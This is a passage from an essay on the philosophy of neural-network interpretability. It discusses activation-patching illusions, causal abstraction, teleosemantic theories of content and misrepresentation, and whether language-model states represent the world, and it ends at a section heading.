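Three hidden units are enough to produce the effect. Suppose a network's task is to output x, which is 1 for a photograph with a cat and 0 for one without. Its hidden activations (h₁, h₂, h₃) are (x, 0, x), and its output is y = 2h₂ + h₃. In normal operation, h₃ alone determines the output. The unit h₁ also tracks cats, but the output doesn't depend on it. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is always zero in normal operation.

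Suppose a researcher suspects that the direction d = (1, 1, 0)/√2 represents cats. A photograph with a cat produces the activations (1, 0, 1), whose score along d is 1/√2. For a photograph without a cat, all three activations and the score are zero. To patch the cat photograph's score into the run without a cat, the researcher adds (1/√2)d, which is (½, ½, 0). The output becomes 2 × ½ + 0 = 1, the same as for the cat photograph. Ablation seems to confirm the result, because removing d from the cat photograph's activations leaves (½, −½, 1), and the output falls to zero.

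Yet d doesn't include h₃. It combines h₁, which correlates with cats but doesn't affect the output, with h₂, which affects the output but doesn't correlate with anything. Patching the units separately shows this. Copying h₁ from the cat photograph changes nothing, and neither does copying h₂, which is zero in both runs. Copying h₃ changes the output from 0 to 1. In a real layer with thousands of units, a search for the direction that changes the output most can easily find a combination like d.

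Makelov and colleagues conclude that researchers who patch a direction need further evidence that the network normally uses it. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions that Makelov's group had found in practice to the way the group trained and evaluated its interventions. The two groups disagree about how to recognise an illusion and how common illusions are, but their disagreement gives no reason to think that the three-unit network normally uses the direction d.

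### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a way to test a hypothesis about a whole procedure instead of a single state. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Participants see two pairs, such as a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches.

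One obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the shapes are the same and 0 if they differ, and B₂ does the same for the faces. The answer is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

Geiger and colleagues also describe a small hand-built network for the task. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ stand for the shapes, and x₃ and x₄ for the faces, each with the value 0 or 1. Two hidden units compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ and replace negative results with 0, so both are 0 only when the shapes match. Two more units do the same for the faces. Geiger and colleagues propose that the two shape units together correspond to B₁ and the two face units to B₂.

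To test this, we run the algorithm on one input but set one of its variables to the value it has for another input. Then we do the same with the corresponding units in the network and compare the network's answer with the algorithm's.

| | Algorithm | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1: same shapes, different faces | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0: "no" | Face units (0, 1): "no" |
| Input 2: different shapes, same faces | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1: "no" | Face units (0, 0): "no" |
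| Input 1 with the face value from input 2 | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 1: "yes" | Face units (0, 0): "yes" |

The last row matters most, because neither input produces "yes" on its own, but both the algorithm and the network output "yes" for the combination. The general condition is τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)), where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same values as running the algorithm under the matching intervention.

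B₂ meets Harding's criteria. It carries information about whether the faces match, and the answer depends on it. If both faces are smiling and someone sets B₂ to 0, B₂ has the wrong value, and the answer will also be wrong as long as B₁ is right. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the face units inherit this content from the variable they correspond to, provided that the inputs and outputs already have contents.

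In trained networks, variables rarely match separate groups of units. Geiger and others trained a network on this task and could not find such a match for B₁ and B₂. They succeeded only after rotating the layer's activation space, so that they matched the variables to directions instead of units.

How complicated a translation we allow matters a great deal. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if any translation is allowed, however complicated, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. The proof needs only fairly weak conditions, roughly that the network is large enough and that its layers don't merge different states. The translations it uses are so contorted that Sutter's group had great difficulty finding them in practice. Still, the theorem means that the existence of a translation is not, by itself, much evidence that the network uses a particular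 algorithm.

Suppose a circuit has one component, D₁, that checks whether the shapes match, and another, D₂, that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No component checks the faces. We can still work out whether the faces match, because they do exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. We can even "set" whether they match, but only by rewriting the rule for D₂, not by changing a value. Many people would deny that this circuit ever compares the faces.

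Geiger and colleagues accept that such a system implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but not that the algorithm explains it well. To judge whether it does, they look at generalisation. If a child really uses the two-step method and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, B₂ stood at best for sameness within some narrower range. They report a similar result for language models. When researchers used only linear translations, locating such variables helped to predict how a model would do on variants of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Generalisation is a much more demanding test than a perfect match on the inputs used to find the translation.

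### Ramsey's firing pin

All these tests count a state as used if it has the right causes and effects. The philosopher William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that this isn't enough for the state to represent anything. He calls a state a "receptor" if it reliably responds to some condition and then causes something else, like a neuron that fires when there is an edge in view. The firing pin in a gun does the same. It moves when someone pulls the trigger, and sets off the cartridge. Yet the pin only passes on the effect, and nobody thinks it represents that someone has pulled the trigger.

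The firing pin would pass rough versions of Harding's tests. Its position carries information about the trigger, and the gun doesn't fire without the pin. If the pin slips forward when nobody has touched the trigger, the gun goes off when it shouldn't, and holding the pin back would have corrected the mistake.

Ramsey asks for an account of how a state does the job of representing. Its role in the system has to make it sensible to say that it stands for something, and isn't just one more link in a chain of causes. He thinks some states have such a role, such as those that a system uses as a model of its surroundings, much as a traveller uses a map. In his view, a receptor doesn't gain this role just because evolution or learning put it in place for what it responds to. Gunsmiths put firing pins in guns because the pins respond to triggers, but the pins don't represent triggers.

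A common reply is that it is enough for a downstream reader to use the state. On this view, a state represents something because another part of the system uses it as a guide to how things are, and that part can do its job properly only if the guide is right. In a network, the later layers are the reader. But the cartridge also responds to the pin, so anyone who gives this reply has to explain what makes something a reader and not just the next thing in the chain.

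Harding's paper suggests one difference: she is concerned with complex tasks that have no clear explanation without talk of representation. A mechanic can fully explain how a gun fires without mentioning information, but an engineer can list every multiplication in a language model without explaining why it chooses a singular verb after thousands of different singular subjects.

Another difference is that the rest of the system uses B₂ more flexibly. A firing pin has one effect, but the effect of B₂ on the answer depends on whether the shapes match. B₂ = 1 leads to "yes" if they do and to "no" if they don't. Ramsey could reply that a gun with a safety catch also has two parts whose effects depend on each other, and nobody wants to say that those parts represent anything. Flexibility comes in degrees, and it is hard to say how much of it turns a relay into something that a reader uses.

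The cat unit in a plain classifier is near the firing pin's end of the scale. If all it does is raise the score of the label "cat", we can describe its whole role by saying that cats activate it and it raises that score. Ramsey's objection is much stronger against such a unit than against a state that many kinds of input can produce and that later layers combine with other states in different ways.

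## Deciding what the state represents and what would count as error

Suppose the cat unit in a plain classifier fires for nearly every cat, but also for small dogs at dusk. If it represents that a cat is present, it misrepresents the dogs. If it represents that a cat or a small dog at dusk is present, the same firings are correct. They are also correct if it represents only that the image contains a certain pattern of pixels, because the dog photographs contain that pattern.

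Assigning the unit a different content can also make its inactivity on an input count as an error. The last column of this table assumes that inactivity represents absence.

| If firing represents that the photograph shows… | Fires for a cat | Fires for a small dog at dusk | Silent for a rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | correct | error | correct |
| a cat or a small dog at dusk | correct | correct | correct |
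| pixel pattern P | correct | correct | correct |
| a small furry animal | correct | correct | error |

All four rows fit the same activations, so we can't work out what the unit represents by first counting its errors. Switching the unit off doesn't settle the question either, because that lowers the "cat" score whichever row is right. Harding's test checks whether correcting a state improves the output, but it starts from a property the experimenter has already chosen.

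The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a problem for the theory that a state represents whatever causes it. If someone mistakes crumpled paper blowing down the street for a cat, the paper has caused their "cat" state. The theory then implies that the state represents cats or crumpled paper, so the person has made no mistake. The same reasoning applies to every apparent error, so the theory leaves no room for misrepresentation. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in "cats or crumpled paper".

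Similar responses across many networks don't establish what any of those networks represents. Landau and Keren (2026) make this objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Researchers have measured whether inputs that produce similar activations in one model also do so in another, and some take growing agreement between large models as a sign that the models are converging on the structure of reality. But two networks that both group small dogs at dusk with cats agree on that grouping, and both may be wrong. Landau and Keren also cite a later analysis in which many of the reported similarities disappeared after a correction for chance matches, which become more common as models grow.

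### Properties that come together

A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In a pond that is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a pellet. If the state in its visual system means "food", the state is wrong when a pellet triggers it. If it means "small, dark, moving thing", the state is correct, even though the pellet isn't food.

Some properties always occur together, so an experimenter cannot present one without the other. The standard philosophical example supposes that every animal with a heart has kidneys, and vice versa. A network that sorts animals by whether they have a heart then also sorts them by whether they have kidneys. Yet the propositions that an animal has a heart and that it has kidneys are different, because a heart pumps blood and kidneys filter it. Testing the network on real animals could not show which proposition it represents. Neither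 could a record of its training, at least if the record contains only yes-or-no labels, because labelling the same animals for kidneys instead of hearts would have produced the same labels and the same final weights.

### Five theories of content

Philosophers have looked for some further fact that separates the causes that determine a state's content from its other causes. The five theories below come from Dretske, Fodor, Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and, most recently, Shea (2018) in *Representation in Cognitive Science*.

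| Theory | What determines the content | What the cat unit would mean | Small dog at dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1986, 1988) | What the state acquired the function of indicating during learning | *Cat*, if it indicated cats during training | Error |
| Fodor (1987) | The cause on which the state's other causes depend | *Cat*, if dogs activate it only because cats do | Error |
| Millikan (1984, 1989) | What had to be so for the state's users to succeed in the past | Whatever made the output "cat" successful | Error, if "cat" was unsuccessful for such dogs |
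| Neander (2017) | The cause to which the state has the function of responding | A cat-like appearance | Correct, if the dog has that appearance |
| Shea (2018) | The correlation that explains how the system performs its task | *Cat*, if that correlation explains the network's success | Error |

All of these except Fodor's rely on functions in the biologist's sense. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to, because natural selection favoured hearts for that effect. Teleosemantic theories, which use functions to explain content, treat misrepresentation as a failure to perform a function.

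On Dretske's later theory, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. If squirrels start pressing a doorbell that only visitors used to press, its ring stops indicating a visitor. But it may still have the function of indicating one, in which case a squirrel's ring is a false alarm. Similarly, the cat unit represents cats if it gained its influence over the output during training because it indicated cats.

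Fodor objected that a small dog at dusk would also have activated the unit during training, if one had appeared, so we could equally say that the unit learned to indicate a cat or a small dog at dusk. The teacher would have marked the response to the dog wrong. But if it would have been wrong only because the teacher had cats in mind, the unit's content depends on the content of the teacher's thoughts, and Dretske wanted to explain content without presupposing any. For a network, a defender can reply that correction is an ordinary causal process. If the stored label had been "dog", the training procedure would have changed the weights whatever anyone had in mind.

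Dretske worried that what counts as an error depends on which function a state has, and that this can be unclear. Some bacteria that avoid oxygen contain tiny magnets, which guide them down into the mud. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with oxygen, which kills them. This is an error if the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free mud, but not if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection for indicating one was also selection for indicating the other, so it doesn't settle which function the magnets have. The same problem arises for a network, because training it to detect cats also trains it to detect the pixel patterns that cats produce.

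Dretske's 1986 solution required that a creature be able to keep learning new ways to detect the more distant thing, so that no fixed list of nearer signs could be the content instead. Barry Loewer pointed out that learning ends at death, so the list is complete then. For a network with fixed weights, it is complete when training ends. Dretske later held that a state can have content without meeting this requirement, but must meet it for that content to explain behaviour.

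On Fodor's own theory, which doesn't rely on history, a state means *cat*, roughly, if it is a law that cats cause it, and if its other causes depend on that law but not vice versa. Suppose small dogs at dusk activate the unit because they share visible features with cats. If we changed the network so that cats no longer activated the unit, the dogs would stop activating it too. But more training on dogs at dusk could remove the response to dogs and leave the response to cats. The dependence goes only one way, so the unit means *cat*.

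Fodor's test also implies that the unit means a pixel pattern rather than cats. If the pattern stopped activating the unit, cats would stop activating it too. But if cats changed their appearance and no longer activated the unit, the old pattern still would. Fodor answered that people can detect a cat in indefinitely many ways, including by its sound, so no fixed list of sensory patterns could be the content. This reply helps less with a classifier that receives only pixels. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* adds that when there are many ways to detect something, there may be no single law on which all the others depend, in which case Fodor's conditions assign no content.

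**Millikan** holds that a state means whatever had to be true for its consumers, the systems that use it, to do the things that explain why such systems still exist. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger, so the splash means danger, even if many splashes are false alarms. The frog's state is used by its prey-catching system, which fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped. Millikan concludes that the state means there is frog food there, so it is in error when a pellet triggers it.

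Paul Pietroski tested Millikan's theory with an invented species, the kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy red and climb a hill every morning to look at it. The mutation spreads only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like *fewer snorf this way*, and no kimu represents red, even though a kimu would eagerly walk up to a red flag in a crowd of snorf. Millikan accepts this result. She distinguishes the property that a state represents from the property that causes it. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could never represent something as food, because it can't see that something is nutritious.

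**Neander** also relies on evolutionary functions but reaches a different conclusion about such animals. On her view, a toad's visual state has the function of responding to small, dark, moving things, because responding to them helped toads catch flies. The state therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and it isn't in error when the toad sees a moving pellet that fits that description. Neander argues that this fits the science of vision better, because vision scientists hold that the brain represents visible features before it represents invisible ones like being food. Her theory has more difficulty explaining how anything could represent *cat* rather than a cat-like appearance. She responds by limiting the theory to sensory and perceptual states and leaving more sophisticated concepts to a further account.

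Shea starts with task functions, his term for outcomes that a system produces reliably in varied circumstances and that persist because of natural selection, learning from feedback or their contribution to the system's survival, or because someone designed the system to produce them. A state's content is the condition whose correlation with the state directly explains how the system achieves such an outcome. If the network's task is to pick out cats, the cat unit's correlation with cats explains its successes. Its responses to dogs at dusk explain only failures, and its correlation with the pixel pattern explains success only because that pattern usually comes from a cat.

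Several explanations may still be equally good, such as one in terms of cats and one in terms of cat-shaped animals. Shea accepts some indeterminacy as appropriate in simple systems. He also sets beliefs and desires aside, so his theory could imply that the unit represents cats without implying that the network believes anything.

Functions can sometimes separate properties that always occur together. If a network goes on to estimate each animal's pulse rate, it succeeds because the animals have hearts, not kidneys. On the theories of Millikan and Shea, this favours *heart*. But if the network only answers yes or no, neither organ better explains its success. Stephen Stich doubted that indication and function together could give beliefs contents as specific as Dretske wanted. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that existing solutions to the indeterminacy problem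 all fail, though he thinks a version of teleosemantics based on explanation can solve it. Experts still disagree about what the frog represents, so anyone who claims that a network's unit represents something should at least state which theory the claim depends on.

### What training selects for

Applying any of the four function-based theories to networks requires a process that gives network states functions, and training is the obvious candidate. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is similar enough to natural selection, because weights that reduce the loss tend to persist, much as traits that help organisms reproduce do. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while training changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, since both processes provide a standard of success and failure. Training also differs from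 natural selection in that it usually adjusts one network rather than a population that reproduces, but Justin Garson has argued that a process can count as selection without reproduction if it keeps some structures and not others.

Not everything that survives training has a function. Hearts make a thumping noise, but this isn't why animals have them. A unit might likewise respond to cats only as a side effect of weights that lowered the loss in some other way. If removing the unit doesn't raise the loss on the training photographs, that's evidence that it's a by-product. The spare unit described earlier, left over from a network that recognised animals, is more like an emu's wing, which no longer has the function of flying. On theories that tie functions to recent selection, the spare unit has lost its function too.

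The online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* explains that if a state represents what training optimised it to detect, researchers can't find its content by studying the finished network alone. They also have to look at the training data and the loss.

Even with complete records, it may be unclear what training selected the unit *for*. Suppose the people who labelled the photographs mistook small dogs at dusk for cats. The loss measures only how well the output matches the stored label, so firing for these dogs lowered the loss just as firing for cats did.

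If the unit's function comes from the loss, the unit seems to represent that the stored label is "cat", since success depended on the label just as the kimu's survival depended on the snorf. The unit's responses to the dogs are then not errors. But a new photograph has no stored label, so we would have to say that the unit represents how the labellers *would* have labelled it.

We could say instead that the function comes from what the labellers meant by their labels. They meant "cat", so the unit represents cats and has learned their mistake. This is probably what most engineers would say. The drawback is that the unit's content then depends on human thoughts, much as the meaning of a road sign does.

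The function might also come from later use. Suppose a company uses the network to unlock a cat flap for cats, and retrains it whenever customers complain that dogs got in. Which versions the company keeps then depends on how they respond to actual cats and dogs, however the original photographs were labelled. On Shea's theory, this feedback could give the network the task of admitting cats, so letting in a small dog would be an error. If someone used the same network in a wildlife camera, and kept it because it detected small mammals of any kind, responding to the dog might be a success.

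Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raises a problem for the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan, which derive a state's content from what it tracks. Perhaps nothing has the colours we seem to see, in which case our colour experiences are wrong in the same way every time. Tracking theories have difficulty allowing for such an error, because they tend to include whatever regularly goes with a state in its content. A consistent mistake throughout training could likewise become part of the content in the network with the mislabelled dogs.

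### Copied weights and Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact duplicate of a human being. This "Swampman" moves and speaks just as the original would, but has no ancestors and has learned nothing. If content depends on evolution or learning, none of his states represents anything, at least at first. Many people find this hard to believe because he can apparently hold a conversation.

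On a theory like Millikan's, a copy of a trained network on another computer inherits the original's functions, because it has its weights as a result of the original's training, just as a newborn animal has a heart because hearts helped its ancestors. The equivalent of Swampman would instead be a network whose weights were drawn at random and happened to match the trained network's exactly. It would respond identically to every photograph, but on a strictly historical theory its cat unit would represent nothing.

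Billions of randomly drawn weights will never match another network's, but if the example is coherent, two networks can have the same activations and different contents, and no experiment on the activations could reveal the difference. Fodor's theory avoids this result because it makes content depend only on what would cause what.

Shea accepts that a newly created Swampman's states would lack settled contents. As Landau and Keren explain, Shea thinks those states could acquire contents once Swampman interacts with his surroundings and learns from success and failure. A swamp network with fixed weights can't learn this way. But someone might test thousands of random networks and keep this one because it picks out cats. That would be a kind of selection, and on Shea's theory it could be enough to give the network a task.

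### What a language model's states are about

A language model first learns by predicting the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word) in a huge collection of text. During this training it encounters words about cats, but never cats themselves. So perhaps its states represent only facts about text, such as which words are likely to follow "the cat sat on the".

Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* reaches a related conclusion by treating the whole system as a model in the scientific sense, like a city map or the equations for a pendulum. In his view, a language model represents a class of appropriate pieces of writing rather than directly representing the world. Its makers construct this class by filtering the training text and rewarding some styles of answer. But this claim is about the model as a tool that people use, so it doesn't settle what a particular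 pattern of activations inside the model represents. For example, the brain of someone who forges letters may still contain representations of the people who wrote the originals.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, 2023) replies to the claim about internal states by arguing that tracking what is true can be a good *means* of predicting text. For example, a system can more easily predict the next word of a physics textbook if its states keep track of some physics. Similarly, evolution favoured frogs that left more descendants, but nobody infers from this that a frog's visual states represent only descendants.

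The reply shows that training on text doesn't rule out states about the world, but not that any given state is about the world. Much of what people write is true, so for most sentences, a state that tracked what people usually write would match one that tracked the truth. This is the disjunction problem again, and to make progress on it researchers need sentences for which the two states would differ, such as popular misconceptions.

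In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) take an externalist view, on which content depends partly on a system's relations to its surroundings and history. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary system that gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a score of 550. She asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank can show her every calculation, but that wouldn't answer her question, and with different training data the same initial program could have learned to guess people's favourite films. Cappelen and Dever think existing externalist theories are modelled too closely on human beings, so they try to keep the general idea of a causal connection and drop the conditions that only people could meet.

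On this view, SmartCredit's output is about credit risk because of how the system came to produce it. But SmartCredit learned from scores that human assessors had given to past applicants, not from records of who repaid their loans, so one could equally say that 550 represents the score an assessor would have given Lucie. If the assessors had been unfair to some group, the system's unfair scores would be errors about risk but correct predictions of the assessors' scores. A theory of content that appeals to facts outside the network therefore still has to specify which of those facts determine content.

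In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière combine history with function to explain how a language model's activation vectors could refer to anything in the world. They require that the model's internal states carry information about the world, which can reach the model through the people who wrote its training text, and that the states have the function of carrying that information. They think fine-tuning on human feedback can supply this function, because people's ratings often depend on whether an answer is true. They also argue that a camera or robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. The difficulty about labels also arises here in a new form, because raters reward answers that *seem* true to them.

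Goldstein and Levinstein make a broader case that language models meet five conditions taken from different theories of representation: their states carry information about the world, affect the output, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from selection. For structure, they cite an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick on the language model GPT-3. The prompt contained grids of zeros with a single 1, each with a description of where the 1 was. After seeing only examples for north and east, GPT-3 could also answer correctly for south and west. It could also do the task when Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole scheme of directions.

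Goldstein and Levinstein concede that structure alone can't determine reference, because several sets of properties may share the same structure. In the rotated grids, for example, the same pattern of relations fitted more than one assignment of directions. They also say that the conditions come in degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly. Their survey is a good argument against the claim that a system trained on text couldn't represent the world. It is less useful for deciding what a particular state means, because a state can carry information, affect the output and result from selection whether it means "cat" or "the sort of thing people call a cat".

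Goldstein and Levinstein consider the objection that cats never directly cause anything in a language model. They reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and the writing then affects the model. They add that a state can represent something that didn't cause it even indirectly, as when a barometer's reading represents a coming storm. They are less sure about a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a very clever octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. One islander then invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller hold that the octopus can't understand what the catapult is. Goldstein and Levinstein think the answer depends on facts the story leaves out, such as whether the octopus has an internal state for the catapult that guides its predictions.

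### Noticing one's own mistakes

Under most of these theories, whether a state is in error depends on standards that the system itself may be unable to apply. The frog, for example, can keep snapping at pellets without ever detecting the error.

A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* rejected the appeal to functions and suggested looking at predictions instead. If a "horse" neuron fires for a cow at night, the firing is a mistake if it leads to a bad prediction, such as about what a torch would reveal. If the network instead predicts an even chance of a horse or a cow, that would suggest the neuron simply represents *horse or cow at night*. This test is hard to apply to a plain classifier, where the cat unit leads to no prediction except the label. But in a network that predicts the next frame of a video, the unit's firing might lead to a prediction of a cat's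 face when the next frame shows a dog's, which would count as a mistake.

In *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), the philosopher Colin Allen proposed attributing a concept of Xs to an animal when it systematically tells some Xs from some non-Xs, can detect some of its own errors in doing so, and can learn from those errors to tell them apart better. A pigeon that pecks at the right pictures meets the first condition, but its pecking doesn't show that it ever detects a mistake. Detecting a mistake requires some sensitivity to the difference between how a thing first seemed and how it turned out to be.

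Self-correction helps with the disjunction problem. An animal that treats a small dog at dusk as a cat, then looks again and corrects itself, is not behaving as if its first state meant *cat or small dog at dusk*, because that would have been true and needed no correction. But self-correction wouldn't show whether a state represents hearts or kidneys, since a closer look would never find an animal with one and not the other.

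An ordinary classifier doesn't meet Allen's conditions. During training, its errors lead to better discrimination, but a separate procedure detects them by comparing its outputs with stored labels. Once the weights are fixed, the network makes the same mistake about the same photograph every time. A language model that accepts images is a more promising case, because its earlier answers remain part of its input. Researchers could show it a small dog at dusk that it mistakes for a cat, then the same dog in daylight, and check whether it withdraws its first answer unprompted and does better on other dogs at dusk later in the conversation. They would also need to show that it had compared the two photographs, since the daylight photograph alone would probably lead to the answer "dog".

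## Whether a content that can be true needs parts

Even if the cat unit is about cats and not small dogs at dusk, it may represent only the concept *cat* and not that a cat is present. The sentence "a cat is present" can be true and has parts, whereas the unit's activation is a single number. Philosophers disagree about whether a state this simple can represent that something is the case, partly because they disagree about what propositions are.

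### Contents as ways the world could be

On one view that Chalmers describes, propositions are structures made of concepts. The proposition that the Golden Gate Bridge is large contains the concepts *Golden Gate Bridge* and *large*. On another view, which David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker defended, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. The proposition that a cat is present is then the set of worlds in which a cat is present, and it has no part for the cat or for its presence. A proposition p entails q if every world in p is also in q, and the negation of p is the set of worlds outside p.

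Any state that would be correct in some circumstances and incorrect in others has a content that can be true. Chalmers thinks a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. In an old mechanical thermostat, a metal strip bends as it warms. No part of the strip stands for the room or the present moment, but the reading can still be wrong, for example if a lamp heats the strip to 70 degrees while the room stays at 60.

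The thermostat's own location supplies the room and the time. If someone carries it next door, the same bend in the strip is about a different room. In *Thought without Representation*, John Perry (1986) called such elements "unarticulated constituents". People who only discuss the weather where they are can say "it's raining" without having any word for the place. Lewis accommodated such cases in 1979 by using possible worlds with a marked individual and time, so that a content can be correct from one position in a world and incorrect from another.

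A firing cat unit could likewise mean "cat, here, now", where "here" and "now" refer to the scene in the photograph. If the program processes 32 photographs at once, the unit has 32 activations, and the program keeps track of which belongs to which photograph. Location within the picture can work the same way. A convolutional network applies copies of the same small detector at many positions, perhaps in a seven-by-seven grid. Activity in the top-left copy could mean that there is a cat at the top left, although no separate unit stands for "top left".

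Millikan would count a beaver's warning splash as having a kind of structure, because its meaning varies systematically with when and where it happens. On her view, the time and place of the splash stand for the time and place of the danger, so a splash an hour later would mean danger an hour later. The splash has this structure even though it doesn't contain separate symbols.

The main cost of treating propositions as sets of worlds is that they can't distinguish contents that are true in exactly the same worlds. Suppose a network sorts closed figures with straight sides, and one unit fires for triangles. No possible figure of this kind has three sides without having three angles, so on the view of Lewis and Stalnaker there is no question which of the two the unit represents. If propositions consist of concepts, there is a question, because *side* and *angle* are different concepts. (Hearts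 and kidneys are easier. An animal with a heart and no kidneys is possible even if none exists, so the sets differ.)

The problem is worse in mathematics, whose truths hold in every possible world and so all count as the same proposition. Yet someone can know that 2 + 2 = 4 without knowing that there are infinitely many primes. Stalnaker answered in *Inquiry* (1984) that such a person lacks information about what the sentence "There are infinitely many primes" expresses. Many philosophers find this unconvincing, but the problem hardly affects a network that only detects cats.

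### Descriptions and commands

A correctness condition is also not enough to make a state a description, because commands have conditions too, which are met when someone carries them out. The cat unit's firing could mean either that there is a cat or "output the label *cat*".

Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) argues that a simple signal can both describe and direct. With her food call, a hen tells her chicks that there is food here and to come and eat it. The chicks don't have to infer what to do from the fact that there is food. Millikan thinks such signals are more basic than pure descriptions, because an animal can use a pure description only by combining it with something else, such as a goal. In a plain classifier, a unit whose firing leads only to the label "cat" fits her account well. Its firing in response to a fox would be false, even though it is also a command.

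Shea distinguishes descriptive from directive content by how a state's correlation with some condition helps the system do its task. Roughly, the state is descriptive if the system succeeds because the condition holds anyway when the state occurs, and directive if the system succeeds because the state brings the condition about. The bend in the thermostat's strip correlates with a room at 60 degrees because the room warms the strip. The setting of 70 correlates with a later temperature of 70 because the setting keeps the heating on until the room gets there. The cat unit correlates with cats, which cause it to fire, and with the label "cat", which its firing causes. Both correlations help explain the network's success, so on this account too the unit may have both kinds of content.

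Zina Ward sets a stricter condition for directives. Sprevak and Fallon report in *Intro to the Symposium* that she thinks a directive state must bring about its outcome in a way that isn't tied to one specific behaviour, since otherwise it is only a trigger. A thermostat setting of 70, which can turn on either a heater or a cooler, seems to come closer to meeting this condition than the cat unit, which always raises the same score.

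Researchers could look for evidence of a more purely descriptive state by giving the network a second input that selects its task, such as labelling animals or picking out the photographs without a cat. If the same unit fires for cats in both tasks, and the later layers use its firing to produce opposite answers, then the firing isn't an instruction to produce either answer.

### The generality constraint

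Gareth Evans set a demanding condition for having a thought. According to his generality constraint, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G. If Maria can think that Tom is asleep and that Rex is hungry, she can think that Tom is hungry, whether or not she believes it. Evans allowed an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as the number seven being asleep.

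He reasoned that thinking that Tom is asleep draws on two abilities, the ability to think of Tom and the ability to think of something as asleep. If these are separate abilities, a person can use each without the other. Suppose Maria could think that Tom is asleep, but couldn't think anything else about Tom or think of anything else as asleep. We would then have no reason to say that she was thinking *about Tom* rather than having a single undivided response to a situation. On this argument, a state that can only occur as a whole doesn't represent that a particular thing has a particular property.

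For Evans, the structure is in the thinker's abilities, which don't each need a separate symbol. In an earlier paper, *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), he described a small language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker might learn the meaning of each sentence separately, while another might learn the 20 words and a rule for combining them. Both understand every sentence, but they would learn and forget differently. If the second speaker forgot one name, they would stop understanding all ten sentences that contain it.

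A network layer with 100 units, one for each combination of ten animals and ten conditions (sleeping cat, hungry dog and so on), would cover all the combinations without any separate ability to represent cats. Better evidence of that ability would be a component whose removal ruins all ten combinations involving cats and leaves the other 90 intact.

The cat unit in a plain classifier can seem to pass Evans's test, but it does not, because the network cannot represent a particular photograph and combine that representation with different properties. Suppose the network also has a unit that fires for indoor scenes. It can respond to one photograph as showing a cat and to another as showing an indoor scene, and it could also have responded to the cat photograph as showing an indoor scene. But the photographs take the place of names here, and while the network processes one photograph, it has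 no state about any other. The same problem arises with the animals inside a photograph. If there are units for *cat*, *dog*, *asleep* and *awake*, a sleeping cat beside a waking dog activates the same four units as a waking cat beside a sleeping dog. Researchers study this difficulty in experiments on binding.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn went further than Evans and held that the representation itself has parts, as well as its content, because mental representations belong to a language of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that such representations are like sentences, with meaningful constituents arranged grammatically. Fodor and Pylyshyn challenged researchers to explain without such a language why the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, describes how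 Paul Smolensky and others responded with neural networks that were meant to combine representations and process them according to their structure without being classical symbol systems.

Evans's constraint applied only to thoughts, though. He held that perceptual states carry information with a different kind of content, which doesn't require the perceiver to have concepts and needn't meet the constraint. The cat unit fails the constraint, so its firing isn't a thought in Evans's sense, but it could still represent something correctly or incorrectly if it has another kind of content.

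### Placing features and reading maps

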